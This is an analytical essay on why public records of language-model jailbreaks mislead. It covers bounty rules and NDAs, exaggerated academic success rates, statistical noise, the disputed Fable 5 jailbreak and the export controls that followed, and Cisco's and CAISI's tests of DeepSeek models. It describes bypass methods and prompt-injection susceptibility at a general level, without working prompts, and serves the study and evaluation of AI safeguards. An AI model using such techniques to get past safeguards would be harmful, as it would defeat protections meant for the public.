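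0DIN, the bounty programme connected with Mozilla, fills part of the gap by paying for jailbreaks of other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards. In June 2026 it listed 41 models and products, including 12 from OpenAI, nine from Anthropic, four from Google, three from Meta and two versions of Grok. It named no Chinese developers, although a catch-all entry for other models could cover theirs.

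0DIN's rules also differ by model. A jailbreak that produces instructions for making an illegal drug is eligible for payment if it works on GPT-5.5, but not if it works only on Claude Fable 5 or Grok 4. Under these rules, 0DIN's future reports would probably include more drug-related jailbreaks for OpenAI's models than for Claude, even if both were equally easy to break. The list gives no reason for the difference. If 0DIN stopped paying because such jailbreaks were too common, the missing reports would be for the models most vulnerable to them.

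### How much hunters respond to money

Research on bug bounties for ordinary software suggests that raising rewards only slightly increases the number of valid reports. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used data from the bounty platform HackerOne to estimate a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 1% increase in pay brings in 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling a reward would bring in only about 7% to 15% more. A company's revenue and the fame of its brand also had little effect on the number of valid reports.

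Akgul and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*. Hunters rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least important. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about scope, meaning what they were allowed to test. Their most serious complaints were about communication, such as companies not replying or disputing their findings.

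The two studies are compatible, since people may want to be paid but not work much harder when the pay rises. If jailbreak hunters behave the same way, the difference between Anthropic's $35,000 and OpenAI's $50,000 probably matters little, while the decision by Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to exclude jailbreaks could matter a lot.

But findings about people who hunt software flaws may not apply to people who jailbreak chatbots. The jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were mostly motivated by curiosity or fun, and they needed no special access to start. The HackerOne estimate is also based on typical changes in pay, so it may not hold for an increase from nothing to $50,000.

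People who can find jailbreaks can often earn more by reporting ordinary security flaws, for which OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), an exceptional report can earn more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI will also run short campaigns that pay separate bonuses to people who test newly launched features for software flaws. If it did the same for jailbreaks, the weeks after each launch would become even busier.

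### What the contracts keep out of the record

OpenAI's biology bounties have had the same confidentiality rule since 2025: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Participants therefore need permission to write a paper about their attempts to break GPT-5.6, whether they succeed or fail after a hundred hours of trying.

Some secrecy is justified, because it would be dangerous to publish a working method for getting a model's help with a biological weapon before the developer had blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. They object to confidentiality contracts that never expire and that bar even a general description of a fixed jailbreak.

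A bounty's effect on the record depends on where its participants come from. In the earlier illustration, 200 hours of public search found 18 of Model B's 100 weaknesses and produced nine entries. Suppose B's developer opens a confidential bounty that attracts 400 hours from people who had never attacked the model, and then fixes the 33 weaknesses they find. The same 200 public hours would find about 12 of the remaining 67 and produce six entries. Weaknesses and entries both fall by a third, so the record fairly reflects the improvement.

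Now suppose that the existing searchers all move to the bounty and no new people join them. They find the same 18 weaknesses, the developer fixes them, and nobody publishes anything. New entries in the public record fall to zero, so a reader would think people had suddenly stopped breaking the model, even though 82 weaknesses remain.

Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Some capable people clearly stay out of bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical, and one commenter with a close interest in the subject thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign can still post their jailbreaks on X, and many do. The public record of a model with a bounty may therefore over-represent people who dislike contracts, whose methods could differ from those of the experts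 who sign them.

Developers can publish summaries of their own bounties. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on the 2024 bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* without finding a universal jailbreak. A single top prize of $15,000 would come to about $5 for each of those hours, so many participants probably had reasons besides money for taking part. The figures are valuable because they include failed effort. They also make Anthropic look good, as did those from the Fable 5 bounty, and a company that can choose which results to release has a reason to favour such results. Two examples are too few to show that Anthropic does this.

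Confidentiality can also affect the records of models outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the contracts leave it unclear whether a finder may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. If finders stay silent out of caution, a weakness they find in Grok while attacking GPT-5.6 may never reach SpaceXAI or Grok's public record.

### Developers mark their own results

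In the private programmes, the company whose model is attacked also decides whether the attack counts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers are tempted to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. They welcome the draft severity scale Anthropic had recently published for cyber jailbreaks, and want other developers to help extend that work to other catastrophic risks.

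OpenAI's public safety bounty shows how hard it is to interpret the results of such grading. At the time of the Effective Altruism Forum critique, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The critique considers the most likely explanation to be that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but adds that too few people may have looked or that OpenAI may have been strict to save money. Each of these would produce the same low total. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, so the total provides almost no evidence about them.

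Payment rules can also hide repeated discoveries. The $25,000 prize for GPT-5.5 was only for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic's public security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and counts flaws with the same underlying cause as one. These rules are a fair way to spend a bounty budget, but they give hunters who expect to come second little reason to file a report. Those missing reports matter because the methods for estimating undiscovered weaknesses depend on knowing how often different people find the same one. Developers could ask for duplicate reports and publish how many they receive without revealing any prompts.

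### Legal risk and a shared reporting tool

People who search outside the official programmes may be breaking a developer's rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that trying to get harmful output usually violates a company's usage policy. Security researchers often have a safe harbour, a promise that a company won't take legal action against people who follow its reporting rules. Meta, for example, waives conflicting terms of service for research that its bounty authorises. Someone testing for jailbreaks may not qualify, because the same bounties exclude jailbreaks.

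The risk probably deters some people more than others. A university with lawyers to consult may stop a project that an anonymous forum user would start without hesitation. That would make careful, well-documented tests rarer than screenshots. The risk could also push academics towards open-weight models, which they can test on their own computers without a company being able to suspend their account. Both effects are plausible, but neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor the developers give figures for abandoned research.

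Developers may also have legal reasons for not wanting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's own records of a risk could later help someone sue it for negligence. An unanswered email leaves less of a record than a confirmed finding. Legal caution could explain SpaceXAI's silence, as could an understaffed safety team.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released in July 2026, is meant to give finders another way to report problems with AI systems. It sends their reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC usually notifies the affected companies, allows time for a fix and then publishes an advisory. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models could in principle report it just once.

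FLARE-AI would help with some of the record's problems. One report with a standard list of affected models is easier to count than four emails, and an outside coordinator has less reason to bury it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to cooperate. It also can't remove attention bias by itself, because if most of its users test ChatGPT, its database will contain mostly ChatGPT jailbreaks.

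Their longer-term proposal is a clearing house that would publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are, and how long developers take to fix them. The time to fix would be the easiest of these to compare fairly, since it depends less on how many people were searching. The frequency of jailbreaks would need to be published with a count of hours or participants, because otherwise it would be another ranking of models by popularity.

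### Exaggerated successes in published papers

Academics don't usually sign confidentiality agreements, but they have other reasons to publish some results and not others. A paper is easier to publish if its attack works nearly every time. Papers often reported success rates close to 100%, but *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that many of these claims didn't hold up. The researchers thought that substantial exaggeration was probably more common than not.

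The main problem was that many papers counted an answer as a jailbreak if the model didn't refuse, even when the answer was useless. Souly and colleagues built a test that asks for specific harmful information and scores how much useful information each answer contains. Its scores agreed with human judgments better than those from earlier methods, which had significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked.

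They also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. A model might agree to help but give an answer too confused for a criminal to use. Such a result shows that the refusal training failed, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would give someone dangerous help.

This finding is from 2024, and some newer judges, such as FAR.AI's, rarely count a failed attack as a success. But the record still includes older papers, most of which concern the same few models. A tally that includes these papers would exaggerate the weaknesses of GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Llama-2 more than those of models that researchers first attacked later.

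### Noise that looks like a difference between models

Even an honestly reported success rate can be very imprecise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and that researchers often use just part of one. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two equally vulnerable models could easily score 45% and 55% on such a test.

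Technical choices add variation too. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on a small Llama 3.1 model under several settings that a competent researcher might have chosen, changing details such as the conversation format and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation.

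Papers also run attacks with very different amounts of computation. With its default settings, the attack that Beyer and colleagues tested runs the target model about 256,000 times for each harmful request. Another attack needs roughly 60,000 runs, split between the target and a second model that writes the prompts. If one paper uses the first attack on model A and another uses the second on model B, A may look weaker only because the attack on it used more computation.

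Beyer and colleagues concede that academics often can't afford large experiments and that a small one can still show that an attack is possible. They are right, since a single convincing success proves that a weakness exists. But readers go wrong when they compare percentages from different papers and treat the differences as a ranking.

Random variation tends to give a model a higher record score when more groups attack it. Suppose that attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and that each research group tests 150 requests. If 20 groups attack the famous model, the highest of their results will average about 58% by chance. If two groups attack the obscure model, the higher result will average about 52%. Readers who remember only the record score for each model would think the famous one was weaker. In practice, the gap between record scores could be larger, because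 groups also differ in their settings and budgets.

### Papers that add entries but few new weaknesses

Some researchers think the field publishes too many attacks of the same kind. In a post for ICLR Blogposts, a series connected with a leading machine-learning conference, Javier Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small improvements. He says a typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variation works 5% more often. He thinks the field learns very little from a new fictional scenario for role-play or a new way of encoding a request.

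Rando would reserve major conferences for papers that reveal a new kind of vulnerability, break a defence that others have claimed is robust, or study new types of system. He argues that small improvements have limited value, noting that researchers still use one of the original automated attacks as a standard test rather than its slightly better successors.

If he is right, many entries in the academic record describe the same underlying weakness. Thirty role-play papers about GPT-4 could be thirty measurements of one problem. In the discovery formula, they would raise the number of entries without raising the number of distinct weaknesses found.

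Rando also records objections to his argument. One is that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so asking them to skip unimportant papers may not change much. He largely accepts a second, that incremental projects can train people who later make larger discoveries. Some people also told him that systems are becoming more robust. He agrees that they are in practice, but attributes most of the progress to closed systems with many components, which are harder for outsiders to study.

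His advice would reduce duplication but could introduce a different bias. If conferences mainly accepted attacks on models claimed to have strong defences, researchers would have little reason to document how easily a poorly defended model breaks. The literature would then contain mostly failures of the better-protected systems, and a newcomer could conclude that those systems are the less secure ones. Comparing models requires routine tests of the weak ones too, even though such tests may be dull.

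### Failures that nobody writes up

Scientists in many fields worry that researchers publish their successes more often than their failures, which is a form of publication bias. In jailbreak research, this bias would hide how much effort it took to find a working attack. Suppose any new attack idea has a one in ten chance of working on either of two models, and researchers try 40 ideas on the first model and five on the second. If they publish only the successes, they would report an average of four for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The success rate per idea is the same for both models, but readers could not tell without seeing the failures.

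Publishing failed attacks would fix this only if the papers also reported how much effort went into them. A group that gave up after trying one old prompt has learned much less than a group that failed after 500 hours. Medical researchers often register a trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Jailbreak researchers could do the same by listing their target models and budgets in advance, without revealing the attacks.

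Security companies probably add to the problem when a new model launches. A firm that sells filters or testing for chatbots can attract customers by announcing that it has broken a famous model, and journalists are most likely to cover the story in launch week. It would gain little from announcing failed attacks, or successful ones on a model few people use. If five firms try the same well-known technique on launch day, the press could report the same weakness five times.

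This account of vendors is inferred from their commercial incentives, and the claim that researchers leave many failed attacks unpublished is also an inference. Measuring either would require a list of everything that firms and laboratories tried. The evidence is better for distortions that readers can check in published material. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with people, Beyer and colleagues reran one attack under different settings, and developers' rules show what they pay for. But nobody has measured how much a bounty or an exaggerated paper changed a particular model's share of the record.

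### Does attention follow real risk?

One could argue that attention bias matters less than it seems, because researchers and criminals both prefer capable models that are easy to access. A model that can't give useful advice about weapons is of little interest to terrorists or researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks of their best models because successful misuse could be catastrophic. On this view, the models with the longest vulnerability records are roughly the ones the public should worry about most.

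Public attention to a jailbreak can reflect real danger, because attackers use jailbreaks and can read the public record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work. A well-documented method for a popular model is therefore a danger until the developer fixes it. For a developer deciding what to patch first, activity on a forum may be a better guide than a laboratory test of an attack that nobody uses.

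The reports don't show that criminals and researchers choose the same models. A criminal can use whichever sufficiently capable model is easiest to jailbreak, while a bounty hunter must break the one named in the rules. Google's leading models are among the most capable available, and Google pays nothing for jailbreaks of them. That doesn't matter to someone seeking help with a weapon, but it could greatly reduce how many paid experts search those models for weaknesses.

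Risk and robustness are also different quantities. A popular, capable model could cause more total harm than an obscure one even if each attacker needs ten times as long to break it, because far more people try. If attention followed risk perfectly, the public record would be a reasonable list of where misuse is most worrying, but a company choosing between two models still could not use it to determine which one its own users would find harder to break.

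## Two episodes in which one model drew the attention

Two well-known models drew similar headlines. In early 2025, researchers announced that they had broken R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, within weeks of its release. In June 2026, people announced that they had broken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Later tests suggest that R1's safeguards were very weak but Fable 5's were unusually strong.

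### Fable 5's first four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

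Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of these answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company added that Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which are separate from the classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. Both sides had an interest in their own version, and screenshots are poor evidence of which model wrote an answer.

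The claim entered the public record despite the dispute. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) stated as fact that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days, and did not mention Anthropic's objections. Anyone compiling a list of jailbreaks from respected security writers would have included this one.

Meanwhile, Amazon researchers had written their own report on Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

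The formal directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) logged the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

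### Which report prompted the directive

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes the administration's alarm to Amazon's report and to a claim by another cybersecurity researcher, presumably Pliny. Most of the other evidence points to Amazon. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury Secretary before President Trump approved the restrictions.

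David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government side's fullest public account in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. That description fits Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, far better than it fits a pseudonymous hacker. On 30 June, after more than two weeks of working with the government and Amazon, Anthropic also named the Amazon report as the trigger.

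The report probably wasn't the only cause. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a similar complaint from a senior official. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and that the directive gave no details. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed for a withdrawal without showing the company why they were worried.

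The government may also have had a motive unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards. A source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the severity of the government's response is even weaker evidence about how easily Fable 5 could be broken.

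Kahn (2026) notes in *'Fix this code'* that it was unclear why Amazon had chosen to test Fable 5. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, so outsiders can't tell whether its researchers routinely test every major model or singled this one out.

### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper before the controls took effect. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave three Claude models code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws planted for the test. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but repaired the code when the researchers reworded the request. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass,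 because software defenders need that kind of help.

Anthropic had chosen her and she campaigned against the controls, so she wasn't a neutral reader. Her description of the experiment is still useful, since it largely matches what both sides said about it. The one difference is that she mentions scripts for testing repairs, while Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. These may be two descriptions of the same output, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack again.

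Moussouris says the experiment used only Anthropic's models, so the paper could not show that Fable 5 was easier to misuse than a rival model. Anthropic made that comparison itself and found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

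Anthropic badly needed that result, and no outsider appears to have repeated the test. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar argument, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The letter is evidence that other models can do this kind of work, which few people dispute, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's comparison.

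The comparison also measured capability, not robustness. On 12 June, Anthropic had said that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. If so, nobody could have reported a jailbreak of those models for this task, because they never refused it. Anthropic had deliberately given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models, so it blocked more requests that were probably harmless. Each extra refusal gives jailbreakers something to bypass and report. A developer can therefore lengthen its model's list of jailbreaks while making dangerous help harder to obtain.

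Sacks rejected the idea that the jailbreak was minor, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's because a successful attacker could do more damage, but that doesn't mean Fable 5 is easier to jailbreak. Anthropic maintained that Amazon's technique had not reached any ability unique to Mythos.

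The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier largely stopped the technique, but it also caused more false alarms, which bore out her warning about defenders. In July, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

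Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's judgment, but it is consistent with FAR.AI's random search in July, which found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

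### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | A high score means | Likely effect of more attention |
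|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | Little direct effect |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many attack tasks | May rise as people try it on more tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | May rise as people refine the prompts |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | Rises when someone publishes it |

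The last column is an inference and isn't part of the draft. The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it.

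Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used all over the internet, which came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, under the example's assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is identical, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

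If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0 too, since weaker models offered the same help. Sacks would surely have disagreed, but the scale would at least have focused the dispute on whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

The scale suits a developer deciding what to fix first, but it would be a poor way to compare models. Suppose two people find equally powerful jailbreaks, and one posts hers on X while the other reports his privately. The posted jailbreak scores higher on discoverability, which makes sense because criminals can read it. But if a famous model's jailbreaks are more likely to be posted, both their number and their average severity score will be higher. Confidential bounties would have the opposite effect, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability.

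Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Security teams often relied on CVSS scores alone, although these don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The article predicts a similar problem for jailbreaks, because jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less serious than jailbreaking an agent with access to a company's live systems. It also argues that AI companies should not own the scale that rates their own products, and suggests that an existing industry project host it. The writer is a founding member of that project, but the concern about ownership is reasonable.

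### DeepSeek R1 and the models tested beside it

R1 became world news in January 2025 because DeepSeek had reportedly trained it for about $6 million and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best models. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania said they tested R1 because a week of headlines had included little about its security. Here, publicity directly determined which model the researchers examined.

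They drew 50 harmful requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreaking program against each model, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. Software flagged the successes, and people checked them. The program jailbroke R1 on all 50 requests. The assessment cost less than $50.

R1 was one of six models in the test. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists all six, and other outlets reported some of the individual results.

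| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Probably 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Between 36% and 96% | 18–48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 13 |

The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader's comment under Cisco's post gives 86% for ChatGPT, which suggests the number belongs to GPT-4o.

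R1 and Llama 3.1 differed by two requests out of 50. The 95% interval for the program's true success rate runs from about 93% to 100% against R1 and from about 86% to just under 100% against Llama, so the test can't show which was easier to break. It is still convincing evidence that both were far easier to break with this program than o1-preview, whose interval runs from about 15% to 40%.

Much of the coverage focused on DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this kind of test so far. Fortune (2025) compared R1 with o1-preview, the best performer, which made R1 look uniquely bad. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave the figures for the two most robust rivals. Futurism reported that Meta's Llama had failed almost as badly, but under a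 headline about DeepSeek. Few readers would have concluded that Meta had much the same problem.

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Their table fits poorly with that explanation, because Meta's largest Llama model also did badly and was not trained on a small budget. DeepSeek may have put little work into refusals, as a commenter on the post argued. Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems from such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to publicise R1's failure, but that does not make the measured success rates less useful.

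### The US government's comparisons

CAISI published a larger comparison on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 against four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with.

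Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. In either set of figures, the gap is too large to be explained by chance or small differences in method. Together with Cisco's result, this is strong evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to jailbreak. The headlines about R1 were right that it was weak, but they gave a poor idea of how it ranked against other models.

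The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The test covered models from one Chinese developer and two American ones, but none from Google, xAI or Meta, whose Llama model had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. CAISI chose its subjects under a government policy that directed it to evaluate Chinese models. It was more careful than Lutnick about the results. MeriTalk quotes its warnings that the measurements had "methodological limitations" and that a model's inclusion did not mean it was superior to any other.

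A later evaluation shows why results for DeepSeek shouldn't be generalized to all Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* covered an open-weight model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI wrote 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model, and reported the result of the most effective jailbreak for each. Even with the best one, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed, so successful attacks might have gained the attacker little.

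GLM-5.2 did much worse elsewhere in the same evaluation. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. A reader would think it fairly robust from the public jailbreak results alone, but almost without safeguards from the exploit tasks alone.

CAISI also accessed the American models through their developers' services, with any extra filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. This comparison is realistic for someone choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese model run on their own computers, but it is a weaker measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. CAISI cautions that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its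 refusal training, so a good score against jailbreaks offers limited protection.

Some tables that include both Chinese and American models can't be used to compare their safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full capabilities. The finding about Kimi K3 still holds, but the assessment has no comparable result for the American models' safeguards.

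### How much a single report can prove

The discovery formula from earlier shows roughly how much evidence one reported jailbreak provides about a model's robustness. If attackers need T hours on average to find a first jailbreak, the chance that someone has found one after E hours is 1 − e^(−E/T). A hypothetical robust model might have T = 500 and a weak one T = 5. After 3,000 hours of searching, the chance is 99.8% for the robust model and practically 100% for the weak one, so a reported jailbreak barely helps to tell them apart. After ten hours, the chance is 2% for the robust model and 86% for the weak one, so a report would be strong evidence of weakness.

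Fable 5 resembles the first case. Testers had spent thousands of hours on it before launch, and many more people began attacking it at launch, so someone was likely to report a narrow jailbreak even if the safeguards were excellent. Cisco's report on R1 was more informative because it gave the cost and counted failed attacks as well as successful ones. The 100% success rate, for under $50, shows that R1 was weak against that program, however other models would have done.

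Neither kind of report shows how a model ranks against others. Amazon's researchers found a way to get help that Fable 5 had first refused, but only a test of other companies' models could show whether Fable 5 was unusual in this. Cisco found a serious weakness in R1, and its results for five other models showed that Llama shared it. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using methods that included an unmodified public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor. DeepSeek had evidently left a known weakness unpatched, but to learn whether its competitors had done the same, someone would have to try that jailbreak on their models.

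## Replaying the same attacks on every model

In a replay test, someone runs a fixed collection of known attacks against several models and counts how many work on each. Obscure models are therefore tested as often as famous ones. The tester also sees which attacks fail, which published lists almost always leave out.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was partly a replay test, because it tried the same 30 public jailbreaks on every model. Such tests take little work because the tester doesn't have to discover any attacks. But the people who discovered them worked mostly on models they found interesting, and their choices still affect the result.

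### 0DIN's counts for three Claude models

0DIN runs every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model at launch. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5. Hall published these figures in the week after the government directive, when Fable 5 was famous for having been jailbroken, but by 0DIN's count about a twelfth as many known attacks worked on it as on Opus 4.7.

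The figure for Fable 5 comes from a short test because Anthropic suspended access three days after launch. Hall therefore calls 11 a minimum and expects it to rise. But much of that rise would come from researchers trying new techniques once the model returned. Their findings would be useful evidence about Fable 5, but adding them to the 11 would make the comparison unfair unless 0DIN also tried the new techniques on the two Opus models. If 0DIN had not finished running its existing catalogue when access ended, 11 is too low even for a fair comparison.

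Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the number of tries per jailbreak or the standard for success. The catalogue has probably also grown. If 0DIN tested each model only at its launch, Fable 5 faced more attacks than Opus 4.7 did, and the counts understate the improvement. They overstate it if the 130 includes jailbreaks that hunters found on Opus 4.7 after its launch, because those attacks by definition worked on that model.

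0DIN also has a commercial interest in the result. The post advertises 0DIN's scanner, which runs tests of this kind, and argues that companies need one. 0DIN therefore has a reason to stress that even the best model has vulnerabilities, but no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's progress, so the large fall is fairly credible. It shows progress within one company, but it can't be used to rank Claude against GPT or Gemini, because Hall gives no counts for them.

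### Eleven published methods on twelve models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and disguised every question with each of 11 published methods. They tried the resulting 660 attacks on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. An attack counted as a success only if the model fully answered the original question.

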